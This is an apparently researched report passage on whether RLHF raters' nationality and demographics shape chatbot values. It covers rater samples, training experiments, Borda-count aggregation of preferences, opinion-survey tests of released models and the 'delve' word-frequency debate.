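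The researchers then selected a smaller group in each country that roughly matched their targets for age, gender and ethnicity. India's group had 775 members, and 74 percent of them had still completed post-secondary education. In the full American group, 33 percent said they leaned left and 17 percent right, while in India about 18 percent leaned each way. Comparing American and Indian raters would therefore partly mean comparing a left-leaning group with an evenly divided one, although "left" can mean different things in the two countries.

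As with the worker surveys, recruiting more people through the same channels would not remove the bias. Suppose that in some country graduates prefer answer A 70 percent of the time and everyone else prefers it 40 percent of the time. If 82 percent of raters are graduates, raters will choose A about 65 percent of the time. If only 15 percent of the country's adults are graduates, adults as a whole would choose A about 45 percent of the time, so the raters' majority preference would differ from the country's.

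Kenyan data workers show the same skew. Those in WageIndicator's survey were about 27 on average, and most had degrees. Labs that want English text will also miss Kenyans who are more comfortable in Swahili or another language. Young graduates in Nairobi may have more in common with young graduates in Manila than with older Kenyan farmers. If so, comparing rater pools would understate the differences between Kenya and the Philippines.

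The right sample depends on the research question. To predict what preference data a lab would get from Kenya, researchers should study people who do rating work there, because a nationally representative survey would include many Kenyans whom no vendor would hire. To find out whether a chatbot has learned Kenyan values, they would also need to survey Kenyans who never become raters.

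## Training experiments: does changing the raters change the model?

Differences between raters affect users only if they persist through training. Training can widen or narrow a gap in the preference data, depending on which other answers raters saw, how the lab combines their judgments and which base model it uses. Researchers have trained models on feedback from different social groups and, in 2026, on feedback from different countries. None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of raters' country on a finished chatbot.

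### What an ideal test would need

In an ideal test, raters in two countries, such as Kenya and the United States, would judge the same answers to the same prompts, with the same instructions and the matched working conditions described earlier. Researchers would then train two copies of one base model, one on each country's judgments, with equal amounts of data and identical settings, and compare the resulting chatbots on new prompts.

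The researchers should divide each country's raters at random into perhaps ten groups and train a model on each, because two chatbots could differ by chance. Shuffling the data differently gives a slightly different model, and so does recruiting different people in the same country. Suppose the Kenyan models give warm answers 4 percentage points more often on average, and the standard deviation among models from the same country is 3 points. With ten models per country, the 4-point gap is about three times its standard error and unlikely to be luck. With one model per country, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

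Repeating the experiment with a second base model would show whether the raters or the base model mattered more. The judges of the finished models should also be people who did not supply the training ratings. Developers usually test a reward model on raters' choices held back from its training data, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this test cannot reveal a bias shared by all the raters, because the held-back choices contain it too.

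There is good evidence that biases shared by raters pass into models. *BA-DPO* (2026) planted known biases in one set of preference data and studied real annotators' biases about length and formatting in another. Every model trained with direct preference optimization learned the bias in every setting tested. The paper's corrected method removed most of the bias, but it works on particular attributes of an answer, such as length. To correct for a preference for deference among a country's raters, for example, a lab would first have to identify it.

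### Models trained on different social groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) drew prompts and answers for all their raters from the same pool, but compared social groups instead of countries. They recruited 1,095 people through the research platform Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The prompts all concerned gender, and the answers came from an "uncensored" model, one without the usual safety filtering. The German participants read translations.

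Men had 18 percent lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. If half of women called an answer toxic, about 45 percent of men would. Black participants had 44 percent higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27 percent higher odds than liberals.

The raters' country made no statistically significant difference to any of the five ratings. However, the results for toxicity are compatible with Germans having anything from 20 percent lower to 8 percent higher odds than Americans of giving a higher rating. The study therefore can't rule out a gap between the countries as large as the one between men and women. It's also hard to infer from two rich Western countries how Kenyans or Filipinos would differ from Americans.

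Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on different groups' ratings, using direct preference optimization and the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison. They repeated this with seven open models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with its scores 85 percent of the time.

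The researchers also varied the rating scale, the training algorithm and how they handled disagreement. The table gives the average difference between the first and second options across the seven models.

| What changed | Measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
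| Five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no scale | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| Every rating instead of a majority vote | Toxicity | −0.084 |
| Every rating instead of only unanimous ones | Toxicity | −0.203 |
| Direct preference optimization instead of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | Toxicity | −0.139 |

Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote therefore changed toxicity more than twice as much as replacing men's ratings with women's. The largest effect partly reflects the amount of data, because raters disagreed about roughly 85 percent of the answers and requiring unanimity left only about 260 of 1,761. But averaging and majority voting both left one label per answer, and averaging reduced toxicity much more (0.229 compared with 0.158), almost as much as keeping every rating (0.242). How a lab combines its raters' judgments can therefore affect a model's toxicity even when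 the raters and the number of labels stay the same.

The raters' identity also had narrow effects. Training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change the model's emotional awareness, and training on liberals' or White participants' ratings of emotional awareness did not significantly change its toxicity.

Black participants rated answers higher for emotional awareness than White participants did, but models trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower on it, possibly because more generous raters approve answers that stricter raters reject, so training corrects the model less. The scores also depend on how GPT-4o-mini judges emotional awareness. If its judgments are closer to White participants' views, a model trained on White participants' ratings will appear more emotionally aware, and a Black evaluator might rank the two models differently.

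Chance in recruitment could still explain some of the differences, even with seven models, because all seven learned from the same people. An unusual sample of men would have affected every model trained on men's ratings. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and members of the same group often disagreed. To find out how much of each difference was luck, the researchers would have had to train models on several random samples of men and compare them.

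### Reward models for seven countries

The closest study of nationality is Oh, Deepak and colleagues' *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026). They used the PRISM conversations to adapt existing reward models separately to Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They left out the United States and the United Kingdom, treating them as the majority view. They tested how often each adapted model predicted the choices of other raters from the same country, and repeated each training run three times with the data in a different order.

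Training a reward model from the OpenAssistant project on a country's own data raised its average accuracy from 58.6 to 62.1 percent. Accuracy rose 9 points for Mexico and fell 2 points for South Africa. The same training raised the average for a larger reward model from the Tülu 3 project only slightly, from 62.6 to 62.9 percent. Its accuracy rose for three countries, fell for three and stayed the same for Chile.

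The models' judgments changed more than the small average gains suggest. The OpenAssistant model began with about 41 percent of the comparisons wrong, and training on a country's data corrected about 27 percent of those errors. That alone should have added about 11 points of accuracy, but the actual gain was less than 4, so the model must have lost 7 or 8 points on comparisons it had previously judged correctly. Data from a country's raters can change many of a reward model's judgments without making it much better at predicting the judgments of other people from that country.

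Even the clearer gains may have little to do with nationality. Oh and colleagues did not train one model on Mexican data and another on the same amount of Chilean data, then test both on Mexicans. Without that comparison, the improvement could come from learning what PRISM conversations look like. The prompts in PRISM also differ by country. The samples are small, too. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 48 percent of participants lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and the other 36 countries averaged about 22 participants each.

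Oh and colleagues also tried training only on comparisons where a country's raters disagreed with the general reward model. Accuracy fell to 47 percent for the OpenAssistant model and 39 percent for the Tülu model, both worse than guessing. Reversing the general Tülu model's choices would have scored about 37 percent, so the training seems to have taught the Tülu model little more than to disagree with the general one.

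Their preferred method keeps comparisons where the raters and the general reward model disagree, but gives them less weight as the disagreement grows. If the general reward model scores the raters' rejected answer 2 points higher than their chosen one, the comparison gets about 14 percent of the normal weight at the standard setting. The best versions reached 63.4 percent for OpenAssistant and 63.0 percent for Tülu. The method assumes that very strong disagreement is more likely to reflect a mistake or an extreme opinion than a shared value. Where that assumption is wrong, the method gives less weight to the local judgments that a lab might have hired the raters to supply.

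Oh and colleagues acknowledge that countries are not culturally uniform and that all their data is in English. They also trained only reward models, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

*PALMs* (2026) tuned language models to match national populations. For Brazil, training on the population's data and preferences gave an overall match of 0.588. Adding written explanations based on psychological concepts such as personality and morality raised it to 0.618. Each figure has a reported margin of about 0.025, nearly as large as the gain. This is evidence that developers can tune a model to match a particular country's population. It does not show what happens when a lab moves ordinary rating work to that country, since a vendor's raters usually follow the lab's instructions instead of representing their compatriots.

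### Values inherited from the base model

What a model already learned from text can also weaken the influence of raters' judgments. The "Love" and "Freedom" example described earlier comes from a study by Christian and colleagues of ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. Each model scored single words as answers to 54 prompts, half of which asked, in various wordings, for the best thing in the world and half for the worst. The researchers ranked the words by score and compared two categories from a dictionary that psychologists had validated. The categories were agency, which covers words about individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", and communion, which covers words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

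When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked words of agency higher than Gemma-based models did, and words of communion lower. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so the rankings depended on the question.

The difference had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a random score from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61 percent of the time, so the two families overlap considerably. Among the ten highest-scoring words, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so they also favored communion, but less strongly.

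Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that the base models gave to these words before any training on preferences. They also compared later versions of the two families that were trained to follow instructions, in 21 pairings of different sizes. In every pairing, the Llama model leaned toward "Freedom" and the Gemma model toward "Love". The gap generally grew with model size.

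The reward models trained for the study used identical data and started from either a small Llama model or a small Gemma model. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed early, then stabilized about a third of the way through without closing. In separate runs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, more data reduced the gap. With either dataset, about 100,000 comparisons or more seemed necessary to counteract the difference between Llama and Gemma.

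That threshold may not apply to other models. Reward models built on Qwen, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned even further toward communion than Gemma-based ones, and the gap between them and Llama-based ones remained after 106,000 comparisons. Two reward models from another team, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. That team's technique preserves the base model's ability to produce language and may have preserved its values too.

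InstructGPT had more data than most of these experiments. Its raters' rankings give roughly 200,000 or more pairwise comparisons, although comparisons from the same ranking are not independent. A lab with that much data might overcome some of the base model's leanings. But Christian and colleagues tracked only agency and communion in these training runs, and shifting many values at once could take more data.

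A second experiment directly compared the effects of base models and feedback. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, trained every combination of two base models, two feedback datasets and two training methods. They then gave the models a task from politeness research. In one case, a person's cake deserves one star out of five, and the model must choose what an expert would say about it, from options such as "terrible" or "not amazing". A statistical model of human politeness uses these choices to estimate how much weight a language model gives to being informative, being kind, and appearing informative or kind.

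The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of base model seemed to matter more than the feedback dataset or the method, even though AI models had supplied the judgments in one dataset and people had supplied them in the other, which came from Anthropic. But half of the runs used reinforcement learning with the same ready-made reward model, regardless of the dataset. Those runs probably understate how much changing the raters could matter, because the dataset's preferences did not set the reward.

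### When hidden groups disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the training data, such as the raters' identity. They proved that standard training then combines people's preferences in the same way as a Borda count, a voting rule named after an 18th-century French mathematician. An answer's Borda score is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the alternatives:

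$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of possible answers, |𝒜| is the number of answers in it, and p(a, b) is the share of comparisons between a and b that a wins. The reward model ranks answers in the same order as their Borda scores. Intuitively, this is because each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number at the best fit, and a higher reward always means more predicted wins. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any answer any score.

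With only two answers, the rule is a majority vote, but a third answer can change the result. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank red first, green second and blue last, while three people rank blue first, red second and green last. The two groups could be raters in different countries, and the colors could be chatbot answers.

Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, but red beats green by five to none. Red therefore has 7 votes in total, blue has 6 and green has 2, so red gets the highest reward even though most people prefer blue to red. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes puts red's reward about 0.3 above blue's. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal trained chatbot answers red about 95 percent of the time.

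The country with fewer raters wins here because everyone finds red at least acceptable, whereas two people rank blue last. Blue would have won if the lab had never offered green. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by defining the Borda score relative to the answers that a lab generates for comparison. A country's influence therefore depends on its number of raters and on which answers the lab generates.

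The rule also doesn't account for how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of the students come from high-income families. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. Suppose the information benefits each low-income student by 10 points and wastes each high-income student's time, a loss of 1 point. If 80 percent of users have high incomes, including the information produces an average benefit of 1.2 points, yet 80 percent of the choices favor leaving it out. A warning about a loan scam common in Kenya could disappear in the same way if most raters lived elsewhere.

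Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average benefit. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that the worst-case loss grows roughly in proportion to how reliably raters choose the answer they value more. Maximal lotteries, a voting rule that can choose randomly among answers, would cut that loss about in half.

Borda counts can also reward dishonesty. In the color example, the three people who prefer blue could falsely rank red last. Red would then have 4 wins, green 5 and blue 6, so blue would get the highest reward. Raters scattered across platforms could hardly coordinate this, and they rarely know which other answers are in the data. It would be more practical for a large, organized group working on a single project.

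Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested hidden context on Anthropic's public preference data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They gave reward models pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a chatbot break its safety rules. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the unsafe answer higher 52 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for one trained only on the harmlessness data and 25 percent for one trained on both. The two datasets also contained different prompts, so the raters' instructions may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference is much larger than any between social groups in Ali and colleagues' experiments, though the two studies used different measures.

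One proposed remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that raters' choices depend on something missing from the data, such as their country or instructions. A lab could use these ranges to find prompts that divide its raters even if it had not recorded where they lived, but it would need other information to learn whether geography was the cause.

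### Small open models and leading chatbots

The experiments give better evidence that the base model influences a chatbot's values than that the raters' country does. Christian and colleagues found consistent differences between families of base models when they held the preference data constant. The effects of changing the raters are smaller or less certain, though no experiment here measures both on the same scale. A lab choosing between raters in Manila and Ohio would normally use the same base model either way, so the raters could still account for the difference between the two versions even if the base model has more influence overall.

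The influence of raters relative to the base model could change as models and datasets grow. In Christian and colleagues' experiments, training on more comparisons reduced the base model's influence on the reward, but more data from the same raters would not remove a preference they share. Larger datasets could therefore make raters relatively more important. But the differences between Llama and Gemma increased with model size, and in Oh and colleagues' study the larger reward model gained almost nothing from country data. Results from small models don't show which effect is stronger in the largest ones.

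The models Ali and colleagues started with were also unusual. They were uncensored, so training could remove more toxicity from them than from a chatbot that had already been through safety training. The researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights, using at most a few thousand ratings. The same ratings might have a different effect on a commercial chatbot, or almost no effect.

Commercial training also has more steps between a rater and a user. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that labs probably combine several reward models and objectives, and that different groups of raters contribute at different stages. One group's preference could then cancel out another's. AI judges could also learn a preference from one group and pass it to later models, even after the lab stops hiring those raters.

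A preference in the reward may not spread far beyond the prompts used in training, either. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) reports that when Starling, an open reward model, ranked countries on 554 questions from Reddit, its ranking overlapped strongly with American opinions. But the reward model had little influence on how chatbots ranked countries on the same questions. If that holds more widely, the raters' country would matter most for the kinds of prompts they judged.

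Labs could run part of the ideal test without hiring new raters. They would need to know where their raters live, and raters in different countries would need to have judged similar prompts under the same instructions. A lab could then train a reward model on each country's judgments and compare these models with ones trained on random groups of raters of the same size. OpenAI ran a similar test on held-out InstructGPT raters in 2022, but divided the raters at random rather than by country.

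## Tests of released models: survey answers and vocabulary

Few outsiders can see a lab's preference data, but anyone can question a released chatbot, so researchers have looked for signs of raters' influence in models' answers to opinion surveys and in their choice of words. Most recent models give survey answers closer to those of people in the United States than to those of people in the countries where many raters live. Human feedback may explain some of the words that chatbots use unusually often, but it is unclear whether the raters' country affects which words these are.

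### How researchers survey a model

The usual method is to give a model a multiple-choice question that pollsters have already put to people, then compare the answers. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. They recorded the probability that a model gave to each option and scored its match with a group of people as follows, with small changes of notation:

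$$\text{match} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(q)}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

Q is the set of questions and N is the number of options for a question. W is the Wasserstein distance, here the average number of steps the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the group's. If a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in the group picks the first, a model that always picks the second scores 0.67 and one that always picks the last scores 0.

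Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The base models' answers were closest to those of Americans who had lower incomes, held moderate views and were Protestant or Catholic. The answers of OpenAI's models with further training were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthy Americans. The differences were modest, with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for example, scoring 0.721 for similarity to liberals and 0.683 for similarity to conservatives.

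The researchers noticed that these groups resembled InstructGPT's raters, who were mostly young, college-educated, and Southeast Asian or White. But they warned that their method could not identify the raters of OpenAI's commercial models, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or the raters for those models. The survey also compared models only with Americans, so it could not show whether a model resembled people in the Philippines. InstructGPT had almost no raters over 65, and its successors matched older Americans poorly. The raters' ages are not needed to explain this, because the base models, which no rater had influenced, also matched older Americans poorly.

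*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to whole countries. The researchers asked an Anthropic model 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. Its answers were closest to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On particular questions, though, its answers could differ widely from even those countries' answers. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, whereas 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose it.

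Most of this model's raters were North American, so its answers fit the idea that raters pass on their country's opinions. However, Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF and found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. Its pretraining text was also mostly English, which could have produced the same match.

The 2024 paper *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* compared models before and after the later stages of training. On 245 questions with answers from seven countries, the Llama 2 base model agreed with Nigerians 2.5 percentage points more than with Americans. The chat version agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. All the chat models in the study showed the same shift from Nigeria to the United States.

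This shift toward American opinion may not come from American raters. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* reports that three of the four main chat models (Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr) learned from judgments by GPT-4, not by people. A model can therefore move toward American opinion without any human choosing between its answers, although GPT-4 had itself learned from human feedback. Llama 2 Chat did learn from human preferences, but Meta had not released the version from just before that training, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the raters' rankings from that of the written answers the model imitated.

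### Models of 2025 and 2026

More recent models usually score near the United States as well. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with six countries on several cultural dimensions. Five were closest to the United States, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The two DeepSeek models differed from the United States by an average of less than 20 points per dimension, and from China by an average of over 40. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) also reports that DeepSeek's models closely matched the United States when the questions were in English. In psychology, WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.

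The exact position depends on the test. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models told to answer as a "typical person" landed among the Catholic countries of Europe. Their answers also varied much less than real people's.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, examined how reliable such positions are. They asked 12 models ten questions and used the answers to place the models on a map of 88 countries, along the two scales described earlier, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression. Two models declined to answer some questions and could not be placed. The other ten, including four Chinese models, were all on the self-expression side.

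The researchers then varied the wording of the instructions and repeated the same question with different random settings. For each model and question they calculated

$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

The ratio divides the spread of a model's answers across random settings plus their spread across wordings by the spread between different models' average answers. It was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42 percent), which means that in those cases one model's answers varied more than the models differed from each other. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between countries on the map. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings.

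A high ratio makes it hard to rank models, but it doesn't rule out a shared leaning. If every model gave nearly the same answer, the denominator would be tiny and the ratio large, even if all the models were clearly far from Nigerian opinion. The general leaning toward self-expression is therefore better supported than any one model's coordinates. However, Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English, and most of the models they tested were small.

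A model's advice may reveal more about its values than its answers to a questionnaire do. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. The prompts covered ten countries and seven languages, and some stated the user's country. Two other AI models scored the 840 answers from 1 (putting family and community first) to 5 (putting the individual first). Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with each country's answers to related questions in the World Values Survey.

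On average, the models' advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, followed by India at 0.82. Japan was the only country for which the advice was less individualist than the survey answers. The advice strongly favored personal choice about marriage and women's careers, but it was slightly more deferential than the survey answers on whether to challenge a manager.

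These gaps are hard to interpret because the survey figures and the AI judges' scores measure different things. For example, the survey figure for a dilemma about seeking help for mental health comes from a question about religion. If the judges' scale gave higher scores than the survey's for the same degree of individualism, the advice would look too individualist in every country. That may have happened to some extent, since Germany's gap was 0.68 points, nearly as large as India's. Nigeria's much larger gap is harder to explain this way.

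The survey answers are also several years old. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the latest wave of the World Values Survey collected them from 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022.

### Do models resemble the countries where raters work?

On this evidence, released models mostly do not reflect the values of the countries where raters work. The advice they give users matches the survey answers of the users' compatriots less closely for Indians and Nigerians than for Germans. Recent OpenAI models' answers are closest to those of Americans, although Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up much of the only group of InstructGPT raters whose nationalities are public. The studies rarely include the Philippines, Kenya or Venezuela. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) includes Kenya, but it tests whether a model can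 imitate a country's answers when instructed to, not which values it shows by default.

The exceptions to the American pattern aren't evidence of rater influence either. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, GPT-4 was fairly close to India, where OpenAI has used raters, but it was even closer to Iran, as was Meta's Llama 3.1. The disclosures described earlier list no Iranian raters.

A mismatch doesn't prove that raters had no influence. Suppose that training text leaves a model 10 points closer to American opinion than to Kenyan opinion. Kenyan raters then narrow the gap by 4 points, and the lab's instructions widen it by 3. The finished model is still 9 points closer to American opinion, and a survey wouldn't show that the Kenyan raters had changed anything. The training experiments showed that base models already differ in their values before any rater is involved.

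Company policy can also shift survey results in either direction. Durmus and colleagues studied a model that Anthropic had trained on written principles, some of which encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. A lab might also train a model to decline questions about abortion, which would remove some of the questions that best distinguish countries. Raters are often young graduates whose opinions differ from their country's average, so a model could learn their values accurately and still match the national survey poorly.

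Asking in another language or naming a country doesn't solve the problem. When Durmus and colleagues asked their questions in Russian, the answers stayed closer to American and European opinion than to Russian opinion. When they asked how a Russian would respond, the answers moved toward Russian opinion but overshot it on some subjects. For example, the model gave a 74 percent probability to calling sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, a view that about 31 percent of Russians held. Such an answer may come from text about Russians and is weak evidence of who rated the model.

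### The "delve" debate

After the release of ChatGPT, "delve" became far more common in scientific abstracts, and many readers began to see it as a sign of AI writing. In April 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the Guardian that outsourced raters were responsible. He wrote that AI companies send feedback work to places "where anglophonic knowledge workers are cheap to hire" (quoted in Elezea, *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, 2024). The software developer Simon Willison (2024) summarized the theory using the example of Nigeria, where raters might prefer answers that use "delve" if the word is ordinary in Nigerian business English.

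The theory holds only if raters from such countries ranked answers for ChatGPT, and there is little public evidence that they did. Of the InstructGPT raters who gave a nationality, apparently one was African, from Zimbabwe. The Kenyans at Sama labeled toxic text for a filter, which would not teach a chatbot to write "delve". OpenAI's later raters could have included many more Africans, but the company has not published where they live.

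When the investor Paul Graham suggested that "delve" was a sign of bad writing, many Nigerians on Twitter took offense. Willison notes that formal Nigerian writing has a slightly different vocabulary, so a word that sounds artificial to Americans may be ordinary there. This is a good reason not to accuse a Nigerian who writes "delve" of using ChatGPT, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT uses the word.

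In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, the Kenyan writer Marcus Olang argued that ChatGPT "writes like me". He acknowledged that he shares its balanced sentences, transitional phrases and frequent dashes and semicolons, and traced them to the schooling that he and millions of others received. Raters with that schooling could have passed the style on to a model, but the model could also have learned it directly from the formal English prose in its training text.

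Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020 and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words between 2020 and 2024, and ChatGPT-3.5 used it 183 times per million. They then looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from different countries, and found no sign that any one variety of English favored them.

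This is only weak evidence against the Nigerian theory, because most countries' collections contain about a million words. "Delve" appears about once per million words in older biomedical abstracts and on Wikipedia. If Nigerians used it three times as often, a million-word sample would still contain one use or none about 20 percent of the time.

ChatGPT's word choices also changed quickly. The later model GPT-4o-mini used "delves" 23 times per million words, about an eighth of the earlier rate, but used "underscores" 1,049 times per million, up from 60. Juzek and Ward suggest several possible reasons, including intervention by OpenAI and raters who had grown tired of "delve".

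### Do raters prefer these words?

In the same study, Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India to compare scientific abstracts. ChatGPT-3.5 had written two versions of each, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. Participants slightly preferred the version without them, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.174). The preference was stronger, at about 58 percent, in the half of the pairs where one version had "delve" in its first sentence, perhaps because participants already associated "delve" with AI.

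The experiment had two weaknesses that could hide a small preference. Forcing ChatGPT to use particular words sometimes made the abstract worse. After exclusions, only 607 ratings were left for the relevant pairs, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a true preference of 52 or 53 percent would usually have gone undetected.

For a larger experiment, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, chose Meta's Llama 3.2 because Meta had released both the base model and a version with further training, including on human preferences. They gave both versions the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. The further-trained version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. Human feedback is a plausible cause,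 but that version had also gone through instruction and safety training.

To find out whether people like these words, Juzek and Ward had the later version of Llama write 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords. They scored each abstract by adding up how much more common its words had become between the two versions of Llama. They discarded every abstract that contained one of the 21 notorious words, so this experiment did not test "delve". From the rest, they picked 30 pairs of abstracts on the same subject and of similar length, each with one high-scoring and one low-scoring abstract.

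They then recruited 400 people through Prolific, 90 percent from Africa and 10 percent from Southeast Asia, to resemble the raters that AI companies hire. Each person judged 20 of the pairs and completed a few attention and language checks. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 participants, 158 for failing the attention checks, 18 for answering too fast and 11 for completing too few items. The other 213 supplied 4,039 ratings and chose the abstract with more of the favored words 52.4 percent of the time.

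| | 2024 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 201 in India | 400, mostly in Africa |
| Abstracts | ChatGPT-3.5 told to use or avoid listed words | Llama's own versions with many or few favored words |
| "Delve" | In the first sentence in half the pairs | Excluded |
| Ratings analyzed | 607 | 4,039 |
| Result | No significant preference | 52.4 percent chose the favored words |

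The 2025 preference is less certain than the researchers' main test suggests. That test found the result statistically significant (p < 0.01), but it treated every rating as independent even though each participant gave about 19. A second analysis allowed for differences between people and between pairs. Its test statistic of 33.2 compares the 52.4 percent with zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50. The same figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the result is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, short of the usual threshold of about 2.

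Participants also did not prefer the high-scoring abstract when it contained "nuanced", the word that had increased most. They chose it in only 46.6 percent of those pairs, compared with 54.5 percent of the others. They may have recognized "nuanced" as an AI word, as the Indian participants perhaps did with "delve". Earlier raters, who had never seen a chatbot's prose, might have liked the word.

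Even a secure result would not show that Africans' English shaped chatbots, because the experiment had no comparison group from richer countries. Americans reading the same abstracts might also have chosen the favored words 52.4 percent of the time, or more often. The experiment tests only whether human feedback could favor these words. The 2024 study doesn't provide the missing comparison, since the Indian and African participants read different abstracts. Juzek and Ward mention age, dialect and the task itself as other explanations. Raters skimming unfamiliar text may take an impressive word as a sign of quality wherever they live.

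### How a slight preference could become a habit

A preference of 52.4 percent is too small for a reader to notice, but training can magnify it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it corresponds to a reward gap of 0.096. The formula for the ideal trained chatbot divides this gap by the drift penalty β before taking the exponential. With β at 0.1:

$$\ln\frac{0.524}{0.476} \approx 0.096, \qquad e^{0.096/0.1} \approx 2.6$$

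The odds of the favored text are then 2.6 times what they were. If the starting model wrote the two versions equally often, the trained model would write the favored version 72 percent of the time. With β at 1, it would do so only 52.4 percent of the time.

This idealized illustration does not estimate what happened to Llama or ChatGPT. It assumes that the chatbot chooses between two complete texts, that the reward model learns the raters' preference exactly, and that training reaches its theoretical optimum. A real reward model could misidentify which features of a text raters liked.

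The calculation magnifies sampling error too. With a standard error of 1.6 points, the true preference could plausibly lie between about 49 and 55.5 percent. At the lower end, training would cut the odds of the favored text by about a quarter, and at the upper end it would multiply them by about nine. If raters chose the "nuanced" abstracts 46.6 percent of the time, the same formula would cut their odds by about three quarters, yet Llama's use of the word rose more than eightyfold.

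## Kenya: lawsuits, a protective bill and Meta's exit

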